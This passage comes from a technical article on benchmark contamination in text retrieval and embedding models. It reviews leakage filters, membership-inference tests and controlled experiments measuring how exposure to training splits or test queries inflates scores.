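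*DenseOn with the LateOn*, a longer post about the release, describes the filtering. LightOn's researchers normalised and hashed BEIR's queries and documents and flagged every text that also appeared in the training data. They then flagged the remaining texts that shared at least half of their 13-grams with the training data. They deleted the flagged texts from the test sets, along with any relevance judgments that referred to them, and left the models unchanged.

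| Dataset | Documents removed | Test queries before | Test queries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 88.6% | 3,452 | 26 |
| MS MARCO | 54.3% | 6,980 | 41 |
| FiQA | 17.4% | 648 | 61 |
| HotpotQA | 55.8% | 7,405 | 2,092 |
| TREC-COVID | 41.9% | 50 | 50 |
| ArguAna | 1.5% | 1,406 | 1,373 |

A query can disappear because it was in the training data or because the filter removed all of its relevant documents, so these figures are not leakage rates. On NQ, document removal may account for most of the lost queries, since any training set that includes Wikipedia will contain many of NQ's passages.

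FiQA is more suspicious because 91% of its queries disappeared when only 17% of its documents were removed. If those documents had been random, most queries would have kept at least one relevant answer, so the training data seems to have contained either the test questions or their answers. This text could have come from StackExchange, where FiQA's documents were first posted, or from FiQA's original training file, which includes BEIR's test queries. LateOn and DenseOn still had the two highest scores on the 61 remaining queries.

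The post compares 11 models before and after filtering and concludes that LightOn's gains come from "genuine generalization". It also accuses two other embedding models, GTE-ModernBERT and the smallest Qwen3-Embedding, of overfitting, because GTE-ModernBERT's average fell by 0.9 points and Qwen3's rose by only 0.6. But these changes compare different sets of datasets. The filtered average covers 12, while the "before" figures are averages over all 15, even though a footnote gives the number as 12. The post's own tables allow a comparison on the same 12:

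| Model | Change according to the post | Change on the same 12 datasets | Same, without ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|
| LateOn | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| DenseOn | +1.5 | +2.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | +0.6 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | −0.9 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

ArguAna needs separate treatment because its scores changed far more than the filtering can explain. GTE-ModernBERT's score fell from 74.6 to 52.5, although the filtering removed only 33 of 1,406 queries. Even if the model had scored perfectly on all 33, removing them would have lowered its score by less than a point, and removing irrelevant documents can't lower a score. Something else about the test must have changed, and it lowered the scores of ordinary embedding models by 12 to 23 points but hardly affected the late-interaction models.

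With ArguAna excluded, Qwen3 gained as much as DenseOn, so the results no longer suggest that Qwen3 overfit. GTE-ModernBERT still gained the least. On TREC-COVID, where all 50 queries remained, it lost 13 points, more than any other model. That could mean it had relied on documents in its training data, but a single dataset is weak evidence.

The filtered average is also noisy. Six of its 12 datasets have 61 queries or fewer, and a single NQ query can move the average by up to 0.3 points. The NQ scores mainly reflect how much easier the test became. LateOn's score rose from 63.9 to 93.1 because it had far fewer wrong documents to choose from.

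*DenseOn with the LateOn* (Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues, 2026), LightOn's July paper, repeated the comparison with 13 models and 14 datasets. LateOn stayed first, but DenseOn fell from third to seventh and GTE-ModernBERT from ninth to 12th. All five late-interaction models kept their rank or rose, with GTE-ModernColBERT rising from 11th to fifth. LightOn's April post had attributed a similar pattern to late interaction being harder to overfit. If the ArguAna scores were the same as in April, they account for part of the July pattern.

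### Tests for closed training data

When the training data is secret, researchers can only look for traces of it in the model's behavior. Membership inference looks for signs that a particular text was in the training data. For a generative language model, a typical test measures how well the model predicts a passage, on the theory that it predicts passages from its training data unusually well. Embedding models output vectors instead of predictions, so testing them requires a different signal.

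*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) describes a test that classifies two sentences as training data if their vectors are closer than some threshold. It relies on the sentence models having learned to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. To check the results, the researchers trained their own small models on sentences from half of a collection of 14,000 books and kept the other half for comparison. They also tested models that give each word a fixed vector. Mahloujifar (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, likewise reports successful attacks on word vectors using only the model's outputs.

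Membership inference therefore has some support for embedding models, but only for small, older ones. None of these experiments covers a modern retriever fine-tuned on labelled queries, which would be a harder case. A good retriever should give a FiQA test question and its answer similar vectors whether or not it trained on them, and training on FiQA's training split would raise that similarity further even if no test data leaked. A more promising test might compare a retriever's performance on FiQA's training and test pairs, since a model that trained on the training pairs should do better on them. That would detect training-split exposure, but someone would first have to try it on retrievers whose training data is known.

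Kernel divergence examines a whole dataset at once. Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, start from the idea that fine-tuning on familiar texts changes a model less than fine-tuning on new ones. They record the model's vector $z_i$ for each text, fine-tune the model on the dataset, and record the vectors again. The similarity of two texts is

$$\Phi_{ij} = e^{-\gamma \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}$$

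where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $\Phi'_{ij}$ is the similarity after fine-tuning, the contamination score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i,j}\left|\Phi_{ij}\log\frac{\Phi_{ij}}{\Phi'_{ij}}\right|, \qquad E = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}$$

A score closer to zero means the texts moved less relative to each other, which suggests more of them were in the model's training data.

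Choi and colleagues tested the score on three collections of texts with known labels, mainly using the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. They mixed seen and unseen texts, varying the proportion of seen texts from 0 to 100%, and the rank correlation between the score and that proportion was at least 0.975 on each collection. Several membership tests were much less reliable. One based on how well a text compresses had a correlation of 0.97 on Wikipedia texts but −1.00 on books, where it ranked the mixtures in exactly reverse order.

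The method works with vectors, but it has been validated on language models and the texts they saw in pretraining, not on retrievers. It also requires the model's weights, which rules out most commercial embedding models. The score has no natural cut-off, so it can rank datasets by likely contamination but can't show that a particular one is clean. On a retriever, it might also fail to distinguish exposure to a dataset from leakage of its test data. A model trained on FiQA's training split would probably change little when fine-tuned on the test split, even if every test query was new to it.

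A more direct test works only on models that write text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a language model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. If it reproduces other test items in full, with their answers, its training data must have included them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval this way. Many embedding models start from such language models, so the test could show whether a base model had memorised FiQA's test questions. It would not reveal data that the developers added when turning the base model into a retriever, and a model that reproduces nothing may still have been trained on the test questions.

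In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), a Google team suspects, from scores alone, that one of the company's own Gemini embedding models was trained on data closely related to a voice-search test. The model's recall was more than 0.1 higher than that of its peers. A better model would produce the same result, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not evidence of leakage.

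### Clean data and in-domain results

Even a perfect search for test material can't establish that a result is zero-shot. In BEIR, FiQA has 5,500 training queries and 648 test queries. A developer could train on all 5,500, search them for the 648 and find none, and the model's FiQA score would still be in-domain.

E5-mistral's developers, for example, found only four copied test questions, but they had used training data from five of BEIR's datasets. The string match makes exact leakage less likely, but the results on those five datasets are still in-domain.

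LightOn's filtered scores have the same limitation. Both of its models were fine-tuned on data from FiQA, NQ, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and FEVER. Deleting documents seen in training from the test sets removes one benefit of that training, but the remaining queries still follow each dataset's conventions. *ItColBERT* is more careful about this distinction. It finds no material leakage but still recommends giving the most weight to a test of long documents, because "domain proximity is not the same as query overlap".

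The code training data for LightOn's multilingual models shows that developers can carefully remove test material and still train for a benchmark's tasks. According to Sourty and colleagues, the data covers every task in MTEB's code benchmark except CodeEditSearch, which has no training set. They therefore built one from CommitPackFT, a collection of code changes, and removed every change that was also in the test, along with exact copies and texts that shared at least half of their 13-grams with it. This was a thorough way to prevent leakage, but they built the set to train the models for the one task in the benchmark that had no training data.

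## Experiments that add or remove exposure

A search of the training data can show whether it contains benchmark material, but not how many points the model gained from that material. To measure the gain, researchers train one version of the model with the material and another without it. Ideally the two versions differ in nothing else, but developers who add a benchmark's training split usually also change the amount and variety of the data, and either change can raise a score.

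Scores on other datasets allow a rough correction. If $\Delta_{\text{exposed}}$ is the change on the datasets whose data the developers added, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the change on datasets they left alone, then

$$G = \Delta_{\text{exposed}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

estimates the gain that is specific to the exposed datasets. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure, which is often doubtful.

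### Near-duplicates of the test queries

Fröbe and colleagues studied what happens when training queries closely match test queries by accident. They took their test queries from Robust04 and two later TREC collections, Common Core 2017 and 2018. The Common Core organizers had reused Robust04 queries on newer newspaper articles so that participants could train on the old judgments. Systems that did so were more effective than the others.

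The researchers used MS MARCO's 367,013 document-ranking queries and ORCAS, a click log with another 10 million queries, as training data. They used a nearest-neighbour search to retrieve the 100 training queries closest to each test query and to alternative wordings by expert searchers. One annotator then judged a sample of 100 pairs. A similarity of 0.91 was the lowest threshold at which 90% of the pairs were real matches.

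For Robust04, 3,960 training queries passed this threshold. Two annotators reviewed up to five candidates per test query. Across the three collections, they rejected 106 of 827 candidates for being on a different topic. After this review, 172 of Robust04's 250 queries (69%) still had at least one near-duplicate, as did 74% and 76% of the queries in the two Common Core collections.

Most of this overlap comes from ORCAS. In MS MARCO alone, only 53 of the 250 Robust04 queries (21%) had a candidate above the threshold, even before the manual review. A retriever trained on MS MARCO but not ORCAS is therefore exposed to near-duplicates of far fewer than 69% of the queries. About half of the matches the annotators accepted were broader or narrower than the test query.

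Fröbe and colleagues then built three kinds of training set. The first contained no near-duplicates. The second contained a fixed number of verified near-duplicates (500 queries for Robust04 and 100 for each Common Core collection). The third contained the same number of actual test queries with their official judgments, as an upper limit on the effect of leakage. Random queries without near-duplicates made up the rest of each set. The researchers built each kind for three test collections and in eight sizes, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples, for a total of 72 training sets. They trained five rerankers five times on each set, and every reranker reordered the top 100 BM25 results.

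The table gives each reranker's nDCG@10 with no leakage, with near-duplicates and with test queries, in that order:

| Reranker | Robust04 | Common Core 2017 | Common Core 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 0.461 / 0.457 / 0.478 | 0.445 / 0.464 / 0.490 | 0.417 / 0.448 / 0.445 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 / 0.373 / 0.396 | 0.402 / 0.407 / 0.419 | 0.364 / 0.380 / 0.366 |
| PACRR | 0.382 / 0.364 / 0.391 | 0.406 / 0.403 / 0.413 | 0.376 / 0.406 / 0.393 |
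| Duet | 0.201 / 0.198 / 0.224 | 0.374 / 0.373 / 0.376 | 0.285 / 0.301 / 0.295 |
| KNRM | 0.194 / 0.214 / 0.309 | 0.316 / 0.343 / 0.330 | 0.201 / 0.256 / 0.238 |

Near-duplicates changed the five rerankers' average score by −0.5 points on Robust04, +0.9 on Common Core 2017 and +3.0 on Common Core 2018. The gain was larger on collections whose articles are closer in age to the web pages in MS MARCO. Actual test queries raised the average score on the three collections by 3.3, 1.7 and 1.9 points, respectively.

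Only five of the 15 comparisons between near-duplicates and no leakage were statistically significant, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Three of the five were gains for KNRM, the weakest reranker on every collection, and two were losses for monoBERT and PACRR on Robust04. monoT5's gain of 1.9 points from near-duplicates on Common Core 2017 was not significant, but its gain of 4.5 points from the test queries was.

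Small gains still changed some rankings. On Robust04, KNRM scored below Duet when both were trained without leakage (0.194 to 0.201). With near-duplicates in its training data, KNRM scored 0.214, which would have put it ahead of Duet trained without them. On Common Core 2017, monoBERT trained with near-duplicates moved narrowly ahead of PACRR trained without them (0.407 to 0.406). Leaderboard comparisons are similarly uneven whenever one developer's training data overlaps more with the test data than another's.

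The benefit of leakage shrank as the training set grew, because the number of leaked queries stayed the same. For Robust04, leaked examples made up 6% of a set of 16,000 and 0.8% of a set of 128,000. monoT5 scored highest with 16,000 or 32,000 examples. In the full MS MARCO and ORCAS data, the 3,960 candidates are 0.04% of the queries, so the effect in ordinary training is probably smaller than in the experiment. The table may also exaggerate the effect, because a grid search chose the training-set size for each reranker, so the conditions can differ in how much data they used.

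These results measure the effect of query leakage, not the effect of reusing a whole training split. The experiment adds at most 500 queries, which the researchers chose because they resemble the test queries. In the near-duplicate condition, the documents and labels come from web search, not from the newspaper collections used to test the rerankers. Training on FiQA's training split adds 5,500 queries, all with FiQA's own documents and labels, though few of them may resemble test queries.

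These results also come from rerankers, so they may not apply to embedding models, which depended more than rerankers on training queries similar to the test queries in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

### Two training mixes for BGE-en-icl

*Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison closer to split reuse, between two versions of the embedding model BGE-en-icl. One was trained on the public datasets that E5-mistral had used, which include five of MTEB's original 15 retrieval datasets. The other was trained on what the paper calls the full data, which also includes ArguAna and FiQA.

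They tested both versions on MTEB and on AIR-Bench, a retrieval benchmark whose test data language models generate automatically. According to Li and colleagues, AIR-Bench does not overlap with the training data. They use "zero-shot" in yet another sense, for queries that come without worked examples. The scores here are from that setting:

| Test | Public mix | Full mix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
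| MTEB retrieval, 15 datasets (nDCG@10) | 59.6 | 61.7 | +2.1 |
| AIR-Bench question answering, 8 datasets (nDCG@10) | 53.6 | 52.9 | −0.7 |
| AIR-Bench long documents, 15 datasets (recall@10) | 74.9 | 73.8 | −1.1 |

This looks like a clear case of overfitting, with a higher score on the familiar benchmark and lower ones on the unfamiliar benchmark. But the individual MTEB scores show that nearly all of the gain came from one dataset:

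| MTEB retrieval datasets | Change from public to full mix |
|---|---|
| ArguAna (added in the full mix) | +27.0 |
| FiQA (added in the full mix) | +0.3 |
| SCIDOCS (related data added) | +4.7 |
| MS MARCO, NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER and Quora (in both mixes) | +0.3 on average |
| The other seven | −0.3 on average |

ArguAna accounts for 1.8 of the 2.1 points. Without it, the average over the other 14 datasets rises by only 0.3.

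ArguAna and FiQA would each count as one dataset in MTEB's zero-shot score, but adding ArguAna's data raised the ArguAna score almost a hundred times as much as adding FiQA's data raised the FiQA score. This is likely because ArguAna's task, finding counterarguments, is unusual. Both versions of the model received an instruction to find documents that refute the claim, but the version without ArguAna data scored only 55.8. FiQA's task is to match questions with answers, which a model can learn from other datasets in the public mix, such as ELI5.

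The 27-point gain is not a reliable estimate of how much training on a training split helps, because Li and colleagues trained on ArguAna and it is unclear which portion they used. If that portion included test queries, some of the gain comes from leakage.

The gain on SCIDOCS shows that related data can help too. Neither mix included SCIDOCS, but the full mix included SciDocsRR, a reranking dataset from the same project.

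The decline on AIR-Bench is also concentrated in one dataset, law, where the score fell by 3.8 points. Scores on the other seven question-answering datasets fell by an average of 0.2. The finance score rose by 0.3 points, about as much as the FiQA score. But when the queries included worked examples, the finance score was 1.7 points lower with the full mix, so the results don't consistently show that FiQA's training data helped or hurt on other financial text.

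The two mixes differ in much more than ArguAna and FiQA. The full mix adds two dozen datasets for reranking, classification, clustering and sentence similarity, and leaves out four multilingual or Chinese retrieval datasets. MTEB's classification average rose by 13 points and its clustering average by 15. Li and colleagues suspect that this non-retrieval data caused the drop on AIR-Bench. If they are right, the drop came from training for MTEB as a whole, not from training on retrieval splits.

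They also found that adding worked examples to the queries raised the average over all 56 MTEB tasks by 1.4 points with the public mix but only 0.4 with the full mix. They interpret the smaller gain as a sign that the model trained on the full mix had already learned the tasks. On retrieval alone, the examples added 0.5 points to both versions, so any familiarity this comparison detects is mostly in the other kinds of task.

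### Gecko with and without labelled data

The "zero-shot" variant of Gecko that Merrick praised comes from Lee, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Gecko*. They fine-tuned it on 6.6 million synthetic examples. A language model read a web passage, described a search task and wrote a query for it. It then ranked similar passages and chose the best one as the positive, which in about 15% of cases was not the passage it had started from. For the released model, the developers added human-labelled data, and they report the scores at each step:

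| Fine-tuning data | MTEB retrieval | MTEB classification | All 56 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples only | 53.2 | 70.3 | 62.6 |
| Plus sentence pairs for language inference | 52.9 | 71.9 | 63.2 |
| Plus classification datasets | 52.8 | 81.0 | 64.8 |
| Full mix, which also has NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER and MedMCQA | 55.7 | 81.2 | 66.3 |

This comparison is more precise than the one for BGE-en-icl because they added the data in steps. Labelled data for other tasks did not improve retrieval. The 2.9-point gain came when they added the last four datasets, three of which have test sets in the retrieval average. The fourth, MedMCQA, consists of medical exam questions. If the whole gain came from those three test sets, their scores would have risen by about 14 points each.

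At least part of the improvement was probably more general, because the last step also raised the reranking average by 1.1 points and the sentence-similarity average by 2.3, and none of the four added datasets is a test for either task. A gain of 2.9 points is also possible without any labelled queries. An earlier version of Gecko that used 300,000 synthetic examples scored 50.2 on retrieval, and increasing the number to 6.6 million added 3.0 points.

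Lee and colleagues compare Gecko with five models that use longer vectors, including E5-mistral and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On retrieval, Gecko ranks third of the six when its training includes the labelled data and last when it is trained only on synthetic data.

They write that training only on synthetic data makes MTEB "a pure zero-shot benchmark". This is true of labelled data, but an earlier training stage used question-answer pairs from online forums, which could include posts from FiQA or CQADupStack. The synthetic tasks also include fact checking, with an instruction much like FEVER's. If the synthetic-only version already had indirect exposure, the difference between the two versions understates the total effect of exposure.

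### Training on one dataset and testing on the rest

The original BEIR protocol also makes it possible to compare exposed and unexposed datasets. Tamber and colleagues retested E5 before and after its fine-tuning on MS MARCO, NQ and language-inference pairs:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 and 2020 (MS MARCO passages) | 55.5 | 73.4 | +17.9 |
| NQ | 37.6 | 51.7 | +14.1 |
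| The other 17 BEIR datasets, average | 41.7 | 43.0 | +1.3 |

The formula above gives an NQ-specific gain of about 12.8 points. But averaging the other 17 datasets obscures very large individual changes. TREC-COVID rose by 15.9 points, more than NQ, although E5's labelled data contained nothing from it. FEVER fell by 15.1. When scores on unexposed datasets change this much, a large gain on one exposed dataset is weak evidence that exposure caused it. Fine-tuning also added a teacher model as well as the labelled datasets.

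A second experiment by Tamber and colleagues separates a dataset's queries from its documents. They started with the version of E5 that had no labelled training and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO passages, using either human queries from MS MARCO or queries that a language model had written. Each set had 56,000 queries, and the passages matched as closely as possible:

| Fine-tuning queries | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 |
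|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Human queries from MS MARCO | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Synthetic, with MS MARCO examples in the prompt | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| Synthetic, without examples | 70.8 | 70.5 |

Human queries raised the average of the two tests by 17.1 points, only about two more than the 15.2 gained from synthetic queries written without examples. However, the teacher that scored the passages, RankT5-3B, had trained on MS MARCO's labels and could have passed on what it learned to the model trained on synthetic queries. Any fine-tuning for search might also have produced much of that model's gain, since this version of E5 had not had any before.

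Two other sets of results from the same paper help to isolate the documents. In one experiment, Tamber and colleagues fine-tuned this E5 model separately on synthetic queries for each test collection. In another, they fine-tuned it on synthetic queries for MS MARCO, DBPedia and FEVER. They used the same teacher and settings in both cases and no human-written queries from the target datasets:

| Test | Trained on MS MARCO, DBPedia and FEVER passages | Trained on the test's own collection | Difference |
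|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 39.8 | 45.4 | +5.6 |
| TREC-COVID | 78.3 | 82.4 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 72.4 | 76.3 | +3.9 |
| NFCorpus | 36.2 | 37.5 | +1.3 |
| Deep Learning 2019 and 2020 | 72.2 | 72.8 | +0.6 |

The last row is a control because both versions trained on MS MARCO passages. Training on the collection itself raised scores on the other four tests by 3.7 points on average, or about three points after subtracting the control. The versions also differ in the number of passages and in how the researchers collected candidates for the teacher to score. The bank from the earlier example could get this kind of gain by generating queries for its own archive.

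A final pair of models shows how much benchmark exposure a teacher can pass on to a student. Tamber and colleagues trained one student with scores from RankT5-3B alone and another with scores from both RankT5-3B and the Gemma reranker. Of the two teachers, only the Gemma reranker had trained on FEVER, HotpotQA and ArguAna. Both students trained on the same synthetic queries for MS MARCO, DBPedia and FEVER.

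| Test | RankT5-3B only | With the Gemma reranker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 76.7 | 87.8 | +11.1 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6 | 73.1 | +6.5 |
| ArguAna | 53.8 | 55.1 | +1.3 |
| Climate-FEVER | 24.1 | 37.2 | +13.1 |
| The other 14 BEIR datasets, average | 47.0 | 47.9 | +0.9 |

The student gained most on datasets that the new teacher had trained on, and on Climate-FEVER, which closely resembles one of them. The exception is ArguAna, where the Gemma reranker is strong, but the students' training data contained no searches for counterarguments, so little of that skill could transfer to them.

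The second teacher is also a different model that outperforms RankT5-3B on most tests, and its training data included other datasets. But a generally better teacher would be expected to help more evenly, and the other 14 datasets gained only 0.9 points.

### LIMIT's training and test sets

The LIMIT dataset allows a direct comparison between training on similar examples and training on the test itself. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built it to be easy to understand but hard for embedding models. Each document lists things a person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Two documents answer each query. The relevant documents come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover almost every pair. The full collection adds nearly 50,000 other documents.

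The difficulty lies in the number of combinations. Suppose a model must be able to rank any $k$ of $n$ documents above all the others, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the similarity scores. Weller and colleagues prove that its vectors then need at least

$$d \geq \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

dimensions. For 46 documents, two relevant documents per query and $\gamma = 0.1$, the minimum is three. In practice more are necessary. When the researchers dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test judgments, they needed 12. Leading embedding models have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, yet they struggled to find even 20% of the relevant documents in their first hundred results on the full collection.

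The models might have failed only because the queries were unfamiliar. To test this, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned one version of an existing embedding model on similar queries about things that do not occur in the test, and another on the test set. Training on the similar queries raised recall@10 from near zero to at most 2.8%. Training on the test set taught the model the task, although a version with 64 dimensions still made mistakes. The starting model and training method were the same, so the main difference was the data.

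The LIMIT result is the clearest evidence here that training-split exposure and test leakage can have very different effects. But LIMIT is an extreme case, so it doesn't show that training splits are usually harmless. Models can learn a query style and a relevance rule from its training set, but neither is what makes the test difficult. An ordinary training split covers the same documents as the test split, and on a dataset like ArguAna the relevance rule is most of the difficulty.

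### Duplicates and training splits in language models

Research on language models has gone further than research on retrievers in measuring how training on some items of a benchmark affects performance on the others. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (February 2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues reported gains of up to 22 percentage points on items that a model had not trained on. They did not test retrievers.

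Semantic duplicates are training items that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. A search of the training data for Olmo 3, an open language model, found semantic duplicates of every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and at least 76% of CodeForces problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, they split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both. For the held-out half, this resembles training on a dataset's training split, since the items are new but come from the same source. They also tested the model on a related benchmark:

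| Benchmark | Held-out half before training | After training on exact copies | After training on rewritten items | Related benchmark, before and after training on rewritten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

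The 22-point gain was on MuSR, and the score on the related benchmark hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. It did not hold for ZebraLogic, where training on rewritten puzzles brought no gain, or for MBPP, where training on rewritten problems raised scores on the related benchmark, HumanEval, even more than on MBPP. The MuSR comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark and may have been unable to show an improvement there.

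The fine-tuning examples included step-by-step solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, so some of the 22 points may come from learning how to reason about such stories. A second experiment has a better baseline. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by rewritten MuSR items. The models trained with the MuSR items scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training.

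In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) examined how test leakage and a training split interact, again only in language models. They pretrained small models on web text containing zero to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and rose sharply at about 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions.

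They then fine-tuned these models on MATH's training split. This lowered the error on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it for models that had seen more, apparently because these models forgot solutions they had memorised. Training on a training split can therefore hide earlier test leakage as well as raise a score. Adding fresh data also diluted the effect of the leak, as in Fröbe and colleagues' experiment.

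The two studies differ on whether gains extend beyond the memorised items. Schaeffer and colleagues used models with at most 344 million parameters, compared with Olmo 3's seven billion, and added the test items during pretraining without extra explanations. Neither result should be applied directly to retrievers, since ranking documents is a different task from writing out a solution.

### Effect sizes by type of exposure

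None of the retrieval comparisons above adds one BEIR training split to an otherwise unchanged mix. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues came closest by removing one training dataset at a time from E5's fine-tuning data, but they did so to find datasets that lowered the BEIR average. The table therefore lists what else changed in each comparison. Score changes are in nDCG@10 points unless marked otherwise, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

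| Exposure added | Change on the exposed test | Change on other tests | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of test queries, rerankers (Fröbe and colleagues) | −2.1 to +5.5 | — | Possibly the amount of training data |
| Test queries with judgments, rerankers (Fröbe and colleagues) | +0.2 to +11.5 | — | Possibly the amount of training data |
| Test queries with judgments, through a teacher (Kalal and colleagues) | About +5 to +11 on TREC-COVID | — | Very little |
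| ArguAna data, portion unknown (Li and colleagues) | +27.0 | +0.3 on the other MTEB retrieval datasets, −0.7 on AIR-Bench question answering | Two dozen datasets for other tasks added, four for retrieval removed |
| FiQA data (Li and colleagues) | +0.3 | Same as for ArguAna | Same as for ArguAna |
| NQ, HotpotQA and FEVER data (Lee and colleagues) | +2.9 on the 15-dataset average | +1.1 on reranking | MedMCQA added |
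| NQ data (Tamber and colleagues) | +14.1 | +1.3 | MS MARCO, language-inference pairs and a teacher added |
| A dataset's documents with synthetic queries (Tamber and colleagues) | +1.3 to +5.6 | +0.6 | Number of passages and choice of candidates |
| A teacher that trained on the dataset (Tamber and colleagues) | +1.3 to +11.1 | +0.9, but +13.1 on Climate-FEVER | The second teacher is a different model |
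| LIMIT's training set (Weller and colleagues) | At most 2.8% recall@10, from near zero | — | Very little |
| Half of MuSR, language model (Spiesberger and colleagues) | Up to +22 points of accuracy on the held-out half | −0.6 to +1.5 | Step-by-step solutions from a stronger model |

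## Comparing familiar test sets with unseen ones

Most outsiders can't retrain a model without a benchmark's data, but they can compare its scores on a benchmark it trained on and one it didn't. If familiarity raised the model's score on the first, its score should drop more on the unseen benchmark than other models' scores do. Researchers can also test closed models this way, because they need only the ranked results that the models return.

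### The corrected comparison

A drop by itself means little, because the second benchmark may simply be harder. The informative figure is how much further an exposed model falls than an unexposed one. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | Familiar benchmark | Unseen benchmark | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the familiar benchmark | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Not trained on it | 64 | 56 | 8 |

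Let $P$ be a model's score on the familiar benchmark and $H$ its score on the unseen one, and let $e$ and $u$ stand for the exposed and unexposed models. The corrected drop is

$$D = (P_e - H_e) - (P_u - H_u) = (70 - 55) - (64 - 56) = 7$$

The unexposed model's 8-point drop estimates how much harder the second benchmark is, which leaves 7 points of the exposed model's drop unexplained. Without those 7 points, the exposed model would have scored 63 on the familiar benchmark, one point below the unexposed model instead of six above. If training on the benchmark made the model better at search in general, the improvement raises both of its scores and cancels out. $D$ therefore covers only gains that don't carry over, whether they come from a training split, leaked test queries or choosing the version with the best benchmark score.

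The calculation assumes that both models would have fallen by the same number of points if neither had trained on the familiar benchmark. If scores fall by the same proportion instead, the exposed model should have reached 61.3 on the unseen benchmark, leaving 6.3 points unexplained. A more serious problem is that the two models may differ in ways that matter more on one benchmark than the other, such as size or the languages they handle.

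Such differences can be large, as Killingback and Zamani's results on CRUMB, their benchmark of complex queries, show. Its eight tasks include identifying half-remembered films and finding the housing law of a particular US state. Promptriever and Lion DS 8B are both built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on MS MARCO or data derived from it, yet Promptriever averaged 31.8 and Lion 17.9. Two GTE-Qwen2 models that differ mainly in size scored 34.6 and 26.6. These gaps of 14 and 8 points, between models with roughly the same exposure, are larger than the 7 points in the example. Unless the same gaps appear on the familiar benchmark, the corrected drop would include differences that exposure did not cause.

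The best control is therefore another version of the same model. Li and colleagues, for example, tested two versions of BGE-en-icl on MTEB and AIR-Bench. If there isn't another version, researchers can use several unexposed models of similar size, but these are scarce because so many developers train on MS MARCO. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) describes one family whose developers avoided MS MARCO because of its licence. They also report an average that excludes MS MARCO, so that models trained on it have no advantage in that comparison. Chung and colleagues' zero-shot score can help researchers find other controls among models with disclosed training data.

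### Sampling error and rank correlation

The corrected drop combines four averages, and each depends on which queries happen to be in the test. Both models answer the same queries, so the error is easiest to calculate from the difference between their scores on each query. If $s_P$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of these differences on the two benchmarks, and $n_P$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of queries, the standard error is

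$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{s_P^2}{n_P} + \frac{s_H^2}{n_H}}$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 30 points and the familiar benchmark has 648 queries, as many as FiQA. With 50 unseen queries, the standard error is 4.4 points and the 95% interval around the 7-point result is about −1.6 to 15.6, so exposure may have had no effect. With 500 unseen queries, the interval is 3.5 to 10.5. The smaller of the two test sets largely determines the precision, and unseen sets are often small because new relevance judgments are expensive.

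This formula accounts only for the choice of queries. A benchmark average also depends on the choice of datasets, and one unusual dataset can dominate it, as ArguAna did in the BGE-en-icl comparison. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) notes that averages over such different tasks are less suitable for significance testing.

Rank correlation compares the order of many models at once. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two benchmarks and there are $m$ models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

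$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between a familiar test set and an unseen one measures how similarly the two order the same models. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The correlation can be high even if the models were exposed to the familiar benchmark, because models that trained on the same splits can keep their order. It can also be low without any exposure, since the two benchmarks may test different skills.

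### MIRACL and CLEF

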